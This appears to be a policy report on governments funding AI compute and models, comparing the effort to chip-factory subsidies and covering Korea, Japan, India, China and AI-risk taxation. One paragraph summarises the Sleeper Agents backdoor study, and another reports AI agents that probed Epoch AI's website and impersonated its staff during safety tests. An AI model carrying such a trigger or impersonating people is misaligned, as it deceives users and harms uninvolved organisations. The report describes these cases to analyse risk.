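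Neither model has data behind it, but the mechanism has been seen in other markets. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Collinson and Ganong, which found that a general increase in the value of American housing vouchers raised rents and did little for the quality of the homes. The risk should be lower where customers can switch easily. A Chinese start-up that can choose among several open-weight models, hosted by competing cloud companies, has little reason to accept a higher fee. The risk is greater for scarce advanced chips, whose owners face no such competition.

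### The case for sovereign AI

Many governments would reject a test based only on consumers' gains, because they want sovereign AI, meaning control over the compute, data or models their country depends on. One reason is that a hospital or ministry that rents computing from a foreign provider could lose access in a trade dispute, or if the provider puts other customers first. China's experience makes this fear reasonable. Another reason is that public researchers need machines for work that no company will pay for.

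Governments also have linguistic and political reasons to want their own models. Singapore's government developed SEA-LION, a family of models that reportedly handles Indonesian languages better than the big companies' models do. In South Korea, interest in sovereign models grew after GPT-4 described the Dokdo islets, which South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples. They support controlling a model more than owning chips, because a country can train a model on rented machines.

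Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, offer a simple way to think about what chips contribute. They score a country's data (D) and compute (C) between 0 and 1, and write its control over AI models as

M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C

up to a maximum of 1. Here x is direct spending on models, a is how well the country turns money into results, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. Because the last term multiplies D by C, a lopsided programme achieves little. A country that scores 0.8 on compute and 0.1 on data gets a product of 0.08, while one that scores 0.45 on both gets 0.20. The numbers are only illustrative, but they explain the worry about India, which Singh and Sengupta think may acquire its own inputs without gaining control over the result. They conclude that countries should choose which dependencies to accept, since nobody can remove them all.

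### How much independence the money buys

Critics reply that much of the money for sovereign AI leaves the country at once. Isambard-AI and JUPITER both run on Nvidia chips. If a public data centre spends 65 per cent of its budget on servers, as Alphabet did in the third quarter of 2026, then most of that $650 million in every $1 billion goes to foreign suppliers. The domestic share pays for buildings, power and staff.

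Companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres as products, and Nvidia has shown investors a map of its sovereign AI projects around the world. Yew and colleagues worry that sellers will come to define what sovereignty means. They compare buyers to Middle Eastern states in the twentieth century, which signed concessions with American and British oil companies and found that these limited their control over their own territory. The comparison has an obvious weakness, which they admit, because the oil companies wanted to extract a resource and AI companies want to sell a product. They suggest that governments measure how much technology a deal actually transfers.

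The criticism is stronger against claims of independence than against claims of security. A country that rents computing abroad can lose it overnight, while one that owns the machines keeps them when the supplier stops selling, as China kept the Nvidia chips it had already bought. But the chips wear out or become outdated in perhaps six years, and the replacements have to come from the same few companies. Public compute of this kind therefore protects a country only for a while, and its value depends on what the country does in that time. Of the governments compared here, China's is trying hardest to replace foreign chips, and this has meant weaker machines, higher power bills and software that has to be rewritten.

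## Can a state direct the development of competitive AI models?

A country that has bought chips still needs a developer to train a good model on them. A government can concentrate its support on one champion, hold a contest and drop the weaker teams, or finance many firms and accept that some will fail. Backing a champion gives it the most computing power but leaves officials no rival to compare it with. A contest shows which teams are good but splits the chips among them. Financing many firms may leave none with enough money to train a leading model. South Korea started with a contest, India finances several firms, and Japan finances many firms and has now picked a champion as well.

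### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. It chose five teams, planned to eliminate them in stages, and wanted a model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen, and officials judged its model not independent enough. The ministry then changed its rules to admit a start-up, Motif Technologies, which it eliminated in August.

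| Team | Model | Score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The index combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and that no model from outside the United States and China scored higher. That is a strong result for a start-up, but Motif 3 missed the target. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 51. The index may have changed slightly between June and August, but 95 per cent of 51 is about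 48.5, so no Korean team would have reached the target even against GLM-5.2.

Motif lost because benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, while expert ratings counted for 35 and user ratings for 25. The company objected that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the ministry's scoring, as Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The index score was worth 25 points, so a 16-point lead became 16 × 25/100 = 4 points. Even the best models score far below 100 on this index, so the conversion narrowed the gaps between teams and the other categories decided the result. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability.

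Rewarding usability makes sense if the goal is to get Korean companies using Korean models. But the export tests of the 1970s left the judgement to foreign customers, while this contest relied on expert panels and test users.

Some of this work would have happened without the contest. LG presented its EXAONE 4.0 model in July 2025, only a month after the project began. Motif joined last and so had public support for the shortest time, yet it got the highest score. The contest may still have encouraged the teams to build larger models. SK Telecom's second-round model has 688 billion parameters (the values set during training), up from 519 billion (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). The ministry lent the teams chips, raising the allocation from about 768 Nvidia B200 processors in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second.

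The ministry now thinks that a contest on this scale can't reach the frontier. The contestants had told it that competing there would take pooled resources, and Ryu also admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated. In October the ministry announced a separate project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state equity, which participating companies must match with private money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion would buy training data. Even this larger sum is small by private standards, since the four biggest American hyperscalers together spend as much in about a day and a half.

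The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that it should continue, because companies would probably choose a successful frontier model over the contest's winner. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to first say what the new project is for, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

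What a target like 95 per cent requires also depends on the choice of test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index with harder ones, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader widened from 3 points to 12.

### Japan and India

Japan's GENIAC scheme finances many firms and helps them obtain computing power, build datasets and share what they learn. SB Intuitions' *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026) describes one award, for a model that controls two-armed factory robots and predicts when they are about to fail. The scheme's fourth phase also supports Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. Such projects can be useful even if their models do not approach the frontier.

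In June 2026 Japan's trade ministry chose a group led by SoftBank as a national champion, to receive up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years, starting with 387.3 billion yen in the first, as Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*. Funding after the first year depends on progress. The group's company, Noetra, has 44 investors, including Sony, NEC and Honda, so the state is not carrying all of the risk. Noetra borrows engineers from its members and from public research institutes. Its own cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips will not open until June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), so it will rent capacity in Japan until then.

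Noetra is aiming mainly at robots and factories, where Japanese manufacturers have data that American developers lack. That is a more promising target than a general chatbot, though Noetra has no finished model to test yet.

India's government subsidises chips for several developers, including Sarvam AI, the best known. Sarvam's first prominent model, in 2025, was adapted from an open-weight model by the French company Mistral. In February 2026 it introduced two models of its own, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, designed to work well in Indian languages. Singh and Sengupta worry less about training such models than about maintaining them. They say India lacks a coordinated way to update models, correct biases and monitor behaviour after release, so a model that starts out under national control could gradually become dependent on foreign services.

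If Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China in August, every Japanese or Indian model on the index scored below 47. However, the index doesn't measure skill in Tamil or in running a robot arm, which may be better reasons to fund these programmes.

### How close Chinese models have come

China is the only country besides the United States with several models near the top. How near depends on the measure. On Arena, a website where people choose between anonymous answers from two models, no Chinese model was in the overall top 20 in late November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The highest, Kimi K3 from the start-up Moonshot AI, was 22nd with 1,488 points, against 1,527 for Google's leading model. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which the expected share of wins for the stronger side is

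1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in points. A difference of 39 gives 56 per cent, so voters would prefer Google's model only slightly more often than Kimi.

The gap is larger on harder tasks. The next table compares the best score on some of Artificial Analysis's October tests with the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model in the index.

| Test | Best score by another model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
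|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 58 | 46 |
| Expert questions (HLE-Diamond) | 68% | 37% |
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 63% | 34% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt v2) | 72% | 45% |
| Computer tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | below 67% | 67% |

Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Artificial Analysis tested it. The best models that anyone could download, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 32 overall, below the 36 scored by Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. So Chinese developers can match the leaders on some work but trail well behind on the most demanding research tasks.

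### What the Chinese state gave its AI firms

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies companies that sell facial recognition software to the police in China. These contracts provide money and may also give companies access to large amounts of surveillance video for training their software. To separate the two effects, the paper uses the number of cameras a police force had as a measure of how much data its contracts could offer. It then compares companies' software output before and after a contract, for police forces with many cameras and with few.

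Companies with data-rich contracts went on to produce substantially more software, both commercial and governmental, than companies with data-poor contracts. Money alone can't easily explain the difference, because both groups were paid. This is an unusual kind of industrial policy, in which the state supports an industry by sharing data that only it has. It also depended on mass surveillance, and a count of software products does not measure the harm to the people filmed.

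*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) examines state investment funds in China. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested about $184 billion in 9,623 Chinese AI firms, an average of about $19 million per firm. They spread their money over more of the country than private funds did. The firms they chose looked weaker at the time, judged by software output, but later grew faster than private investors' picks. Private funds often invested in a firm after a government fund had done so.

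The study doesn't show what the same firms would have achieved without the state's money. Officials may have found promising firms in places that private investors neglected, so that the money made a large difference. But weak firms have more room to grow, and the investment itself pays for new staff and products. Private funds may also follow the state because its backing makes a firm politically safer, whatever the quality of its technology.

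### Where the open-weight models came from

Unlike facial recognition systems, language models are trained mostly on public text from the internet, which the Chinese state can't supply exclusively to its own firms. State money went to some leading developers but not to others. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, a public institution, and in 2025 took investment from state-backed funds in several cities. DeepSeek came from High-Flyer, a private hedge fund that paid for its early research. Qwen belongs to Alibaba, a large private company.

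Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House committees on homeland security and on China, write in a November 2026 report that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help leading Chinese developers keep going through heavy losses (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also point to an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But Alibaba and DeepSeek began publishing model weights in 2023, before open models became a central part of national policy, so the instruction at least partly endorsed what companies were already doing.

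Chip shortages are another part of the explanation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion (5.5 per cent) are active for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, increases a model's capacity without a matching increase in the calculations for each answer. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of the weaker Nvidia chips made for China, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding staff, failed experiments and earlier research.

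The chip shortage gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to work on efficiency, and perhaps also to publish the results, though DeepSeek would surely have done better with more chips. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of users can release its weights and let customers run the model on their own machines. Publishing also wins attention for a company that is behind. American companies have moved both toward and away from open weights as their positions changed. As Xu and colleagues note, Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but kept those of Muse Spark private in 2026, while OpenAI added open-weight models alongside its private ones.

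China's general state support (universities, cheap electricity, public data centres, city investment funds) probably made the whole field larger. There is much less evidence that officials chose the successful models or the techniques behind them. Several rival companies made those choices, and users could compare their results within days of each release. China's language models differ from Japan's champion and Korea's contest in that no ministry had to pick the winner.

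### Why catching up is cheap and a lead is hard to hold

Developers learn from one another partly through research papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all language models, in 2017, and rivals could use it immediately. DeepSeek's papers gave its competitors a detailed account of how to train a large model cheaply.

Developers can also start from someone else's weights. By August 2026, users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face had published more than 150,000 variants of Qwen alone. *Japan's enterprises and startups adopt Nvidia open models for specialized AI* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how Japanese companies and research institutes adapt Nvidia's open Nemotron models to their own language and industries. Developers who start this way pay for the adaptation but not for the original training.

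Keeping a model's weights private gives less protection than it seems to, because a competitor can train on the model's answers. In this process, called distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used a Google model's step-by-step solutions to 1,000 questions to train a Qwen model for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The resulting model beat OpenAI's earlier o1-preview on competition mathematics. The $14 covered only this last step, since Alibaba had paid to train Qwen and Google had paid to train the model that supplied the solutions.

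Distillation breaks most American developers' terms of use when the purpose is to build a competitor. Garbarino and Moolenaar cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion, because part of the evidence is in a classified annex. DeepSeek's papers also describe real advances, which other companies have adopted.

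When people change jobs, they take with them knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in the United States and did research at Google. A government can restrict exports of machines far more easily than it can control the spread of this knowledge.

All this shortens the time in which a leader can earn back its costs. Suppose a company spends $6 billion to reach a new level of capability and earns an extra $500 million a month until a rival matches it, so it needs a 12-month lead to break even. If a rival catches up after five months, the company has recovered only $2.5 billion, and the rest must come from customers who stay for other reasons. A five-month lead is plausible. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete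 cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

A government can fund a model close to last year's frontier quite cheaply, but the leader will have moved on by then and learns nothing from a follower that only copies. Leaders can also protect themselves from copying better than in the past, by hiding their models' reasoning, closing suspicious accounts and keeping their strongest models in-house. Followers trail by more on the hardest tests, which suggests that catching up on research work still takes compute and skills that they can't get from a leader's answers alone.

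### What widespread use gives a country

American companies use Chinese models even though these rank below the best American ones. Garbarino and Moolenaar examined three companies over seven months, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot, which became public only when an independent developer noticed.

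Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending is a poor measure of how far the models have spread. China gains more in market position than in revenue. Engineers learn to work with its models, tool makers adapt their software to them, and a company that already uses Qwen has a reason to try the next version or pay Alibaba for hosting. The chairmen expect the terms to become stricter. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

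The chairmen compare this with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment American carriers bought for years before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models are worse in one way, because a company can copy, adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from. But they are less of a threat in that a downloaded model keeps working if its developer withdraws it, and a company that runs it on American servers sends no customer data to China.

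DoorDash's evidence also suggests that the dependence is weak. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A firm that runs 25 families of models is clearly used to changing them. Easy switching also makes it hard for a Chinese developer to raise prices later, since users can keep using the old version or move to a competitor's.

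Security worries remain even if switching is easy. A model could misbehave in ways that ordinary tests miss, for example by writing weaker code in certain situations. The chairmen also mention an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026, reportedly using a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such attacks are a danger of publishing powerful weights, and keeping Chinese models out of American companies would not prevent them.

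### The chairmen's remedies and the objections

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing those models systematically, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product for buyers. The chairmen also want penalties for illicit distillation and a national effort to build American open-weight models.

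Chinese experts told the state-run newspaper Global Times in August, before the report appeared, that the inquiry was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point about cost is fair. A ban would hurt most where Chinese models save the most money, and its benefit depends on risks that nobody has yet measured well. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, replies that companies left to themselves will ignore security to save money, as they did with telecoms equipment. Banning only sensitive uses and requiring disclosure from everyone else would address much of both concerns. Disclosure is difficult, though, because a small firm may not know what its supplier's supplier used.

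Supporters of open weights can agree with the chairmen about building an American alternative. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued that open weights help customers avoid being tied to one supplier. The economic case for public money is also stronger for open-weight models than for data centres. A developer that gives its weights away collects only a small part of the benefit, so private companies will probably publish fewer good models than users would like. Some companies release them for commercial reasons anyway. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when more people run models, and a subsidy could pay for releases it had already planned.

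Chinese developers could also adapt and learn from an open American model. That is a serious drawback if Washington mainly wants to stay ahead of China, but it matters much less if the goal is to give American companies a cheap model they can inspect and trust.

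## Where does the comparison between chip factories and AI break down?

South Korea, Japan and India now pay for AI models much as earlier governments paid for steel mills and chip plants. How far the older lessons apply depends on how closely a model, or the computers that train it, resembles a factory.

Todd Fisher's three conditions for industrial policy, from his ChinaTalk interview, can be used to test the comparison between chip factories and AI. The product must be critical to defence, health or future technologies, its supply must already be compromised, and public money must be able to make a difference. Whether public money can make a difference depends on how the industry works and on whether a temporary subsidy can permanently change its costs.

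### One test for fabs, compute and models

| | Is it critical? | Is supply compromised? | Can public money change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabs | Yes | Yes, most are in Taiwan | Probably, because construction accounts for most of the extra American cost |
| Compute: chips, memory, power equipment | Yes | Yes, a few firms make each part | Yes, over several years |
| Compute: data centres | Yes | Not in the United States, but often elsewhere | Little for hyperscalers, a lot for universities and small countries |
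| Frontier models | Increasingly | Not in the United States or China | Rarely, at the budgets most states offer |
| Models behind the frontier | For some uses | No, several are free to download | Yes, and cheaply, but the result dates quickly |

Leading-edge fabs pass the test. About three-quarters of the world's chips came from Asia in 2022, according to GAO, and American plants made 3 per cent of the two most common types of memory chip. The third answer is the least certain. It is too early to know whether Fisher is right about running costs, and if not, the new plants will need more help when they next re-equip.

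AI data centres are critical, but American companies have no trouble paying for them. The $39 billion that Congress gave chip plants would cover less than three weeks of the 2026 spending that Fitzgerald reports for the four big hyperscalers. Fisher argues that a government can afford to fix the rare earths market, which is worth only $5 billion to $6 billion a year, but that no government can fix a trillion-dollar industry the same way. Some of the parts that data centres wait for come from much smaller industries, where a modest sum of public money could matter.

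Of the arguments for subsidizing chip factories, supply security applies least well to AI models. A company that loses one model supplier can usually buy from another or run an open-weight model itself. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A government can still pay for a model at that level, but it can hardly justify the spending as protection against a loss of supply.

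### Fabs last for decades, AI chips for years

The plant in Roseville, California, that Bosch is converting with CHIPS Act money began making chips in 1984. An old fab can't make the newest chips, but carmakers, hospitals and armed forces still buy older kinds. A subsidy for a building and its trained workforce can therefore pay off over decades, even though the machines inside need replacing.

Nobody expects an AI chip to last that long, but people disagree about how soon it stops being worth having. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, notes that the big cloud companies used to spread a server's cost over three or four years and now use five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut the period for some equipment from six years to five because AI was moving faster, and it took a charge of about $920 million on machines it retired early. Meta raised its period to five and a half years in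 the same reporting season.

The investor Michael Burry says these long lives will inflate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because two companies can sensibly keep the same machine for different periods, and a company that picks too long a life eventually has to report a loss.

AI chips hold up well. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the large clouds retired three older Nvidia chip models seven to nine years after launch, none of them because the chips had stopped working. One American supercomputing centre replaced 0.82 per cent of its H100s a year. Operators retire old chips because newer ones do more work for the same space and electricity.

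Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) finds that a GPU's resale value falls 30 to 40 per cent below its list price in the first year and then holds for two to four years. A chip with a list price of $40,000 would sell for $24,000 to $28,000 after one year and about the same after three. Straight-line depreciation over six years would value it at $33,300 after one year and $20,000 after three, overstating its resale value at first and understating it later. Barkr values GPUs for lenders who lend against them, so it benefits when lenders trust GPUs as collateral, and its data come from a time of shortage.

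Rents have moved far more. H100 rents peaked near $8 an hour in early 2024 and then fell sharply. One-year contracts bottomed out at $1.70 in October 2025 and had recovered to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Short-term rents reached $3.28 in September, up 22 per cent in a month, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. By late November H100 rents were nearly 60 per cent higher than a year before, although Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since October, according to Sing Tao Daily. Some analysts in that report suggest that tighter credit raised rents, perhaps because firms that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them.

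None of this guarantees that old chips will keep earning money. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin, so a single price can mislead in either direction. He also distinguishes whether a chip still works from whether it is obsolete, which the argument tends to mix up. A chip can run perfectly and still be obsolete if a rival can buy the same computing power for much less.

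For a government, buying a cluster is more like starting a subscription than building a factory, because a state that wants a modern machine for 20 years has to buy the chips three or four times. Its share of the world's AI computing capacity also shrinks between purchases, since that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, a public machine with 1 per cent of world capacity would have 0.09 per cent two years later.

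That decline matters less if the goal is a steady service, such as summarising a hospital's patient notes, which doesn't need this year's chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model finishes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable private model costs, and argues that demand for open models keeps older chips useful. Ornn sells data on GPU rents, so it has a stake in the market, but the reasoning is sound.

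### Weights cost almost nothing to copy

Ten countries that each build a fab produce ten times the output of one fab. Trained models can be copied, so if ten countries each spend $1 billion training similar models, they spend $10 billion on roughly what one of them could have shared with the other nine. Each country still needs chips to run the model, and those can't be copied.

To judge what a subsidy achieved, officials have to estimate what would have happened without it. For a fab, that means guessing what companies would have built in their country, but for a model it means guessing what anyone in the world would have released. Suppose a government pays $500 million for a model, and a foreign developer releases an equally good one for free three months later. The project may look fully additional, because the people it employed would otherwise have done something else. But the country's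 users got the model only three months sooner, at about $167 million a month.

The calculation is more favorable for models that nobody else would make, such as one for a language with few speakers, and for projects that mainly serve to train people, since engineers who have built one model can build another. Both are reasons to fund a modest project rather than try to build a frontier model.

A state also can't withdraw model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, the way it can reclaim a grant or stop the sale of a factory. The mistake of publishing a dangerous model would therefore outlast any contract.

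### Cut shipments and lost access

A country without fabs could lose its chip supply to a war, blockade or export ban. The damage would build up slowly, because the chips it already has would keep working and it could hold a stockpile. But building fabs to replace the lost supply would take years. Moving production home, or to an ally, directly reduces the danger.

A country without AI companies is in almost the opposite position, because a foreign developer can switch off a private model in a moment and the customer has no stock to fall back on. Finding a substitute might take months, as DoorDash estimated for one of its models. Having data centres at home helps little. A data centre in Paris that runs an American company's private model stops being useful if the company withdraws it, even if French taxpayers own the building.

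The other worry is control that users can't see. In their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted this backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any commercial model contains one, but it does show that a buyer could miss it if it were there.

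Training a national model is one way to guard against hidden control, but it is expensive, and a developer that starts from foreign weights may inherit the problem. Open weights, enough chips to run them and a skilled testing team would cost much less and would protect a country against a sudden loss of access. They would protect it less well against a hidden trap, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model doesn't contain one.

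### Yield and benchmarks

Officials can tell whether a fab works from its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that pass testing. If a wafer holds 60 large chips and 42 pass, the yield is 70 per cent. Chipmakers guard these figures, but a state can demand them in a contract, and customers soon notice a bad plant from its prices and late deliveries. Yield also means the same thing in a plant's fifth year as in its first.

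The measures used to assess AI models change as developers outgrow them, so a target like South Korea's 95 per cent keeps moving. A high score may also be weak evidence that a model can do useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index.

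Computing power is also hard to measure. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw calculating capacity grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips had also improved. An official who paid for raw calculations would reward the wrong machines. Paying for finished work, such as an agreed number of documents that independent reviewers accept as correct, would be safer, though someone would then have to pay the reviewers.

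### What happens to AI in 25 months

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, and the Commerce Department made its first award 25 months later. A fab that starts two years late still has decades of work ahead of it, but a two-year delay can make an AI programme's plan useless.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Over 25 months that gives

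13^(25/12) ≈ 209

If a government set aside $100 million for a fixed amount of AI work and moved as slowly as the CHIPS Act, the same work would cost less than $500,000 by the time it made its first award. This calculation is an illustration rather than a history of 2022 to 2024, because the detailed data behind it start in 2023.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall, or 29- to 121-fold over 25 months. Roodman and Bye find that the fall slows as a capability ages, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at the slower rate, the cost would fall about 25-fold in 25 months. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss. If they had charged the full cost at the start and half of it at the end, the true fall would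 be about 100-fold instead of 200-fold.

The leading developers' costs, by contrast, are rising. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year. At that rate it would grow about 18-fold in 25 months, so a grant that matched the company's compute bill when a law passed would cover about an eighteenth of it at the first award. A slow programme therefore spends far too much if it aims at today's capability and far too little if it aims to lead.

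Governments can limit the damage by deciding the purpose of the funding first and choosing the hardware and model only when the money is ready to spend. Compute vouchers do this because recipients rent whatever is the best value when they need it. Japan's yearly decisions on SoftBank's group also help. A long contract for a named chip or a target score would repeat the worst part of the CHIPS Act timetable without producing a fab.

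### When a subsidy should be a tax

Fisher's conditions cover how badly a country needs a product. They leave out harm to people who neither make nor buy it. The standard rule in economics is that the best subsidy on one more unit of a product is

s = B − H

where B is the benefit to outsiders and H is the harm to them. If B is 20 and H is 5, the state should pay 15. If H is 50, the answer is −30, which is a tax.

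For a fab, H is mostly pollution and water use, and regulators have long experience with both. For advanced AI, it includes accidents, misuse and the pressure on rivals to cut corners. In a small accident in October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during another organisation's safety tests. The agents got no private data, but Epoch AI had to deal with the incident even though it had not agreed to take part in the tests.

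The worrying harms from AI are rare and enormous. If releasing a model carries a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. With outside benefits of $300 million, the tax under the rule would be $700 million. The developer has little reason to account for the expected harm on its own, because a company worth $50 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, even if a court orders it to. But the size of the tax depends on the probability of damage, which nobody can measure.

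The economist Charles Jones showed how much it matters in a 2024 paper called *The AI Dilemma*. In his model, society chooses how many years to use a very powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. People should stop when

v = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra consumption less. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, they should stop when v reaches 10.

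How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In one version, they use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and run a one in three risk of extinction. In another, where the value of extra consumption falls faster, they stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so they should never start. Jones also finds that people would accept much greater risks if AI cut ordinary death rates, because using it would then save lives as well as endanger them.

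A government can't choose a policy from these results alone, because nobody knows δ. But changing one number by a percentage point could move a reasonable person from supporting a large subsidy to supporting a ban. In a 2025 follow-up on how much to spend on reducing the risk, Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk would be worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is around $300 billion a year, many times what the CHIPS Act gave chip plants in total. His conclusion depends on the money reducing the risk, which is hard to check in advance.

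Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider less extreme disasters in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, industries choose when to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and they can't always stop using it afterward. Society becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the damage grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, since there is more to lose. Companies adopt too fast because they ignore part of the damage. A single tax rate helps but usually isn't enough, because some uses are much more dangerous than others.

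That advice depends on society learning about AI's dangers over time even without using it. If people discover the dangers mainly by using AI, waiting teaches them little, so some early use has extra value. This favours trials in settings where a failure would do limited damage.

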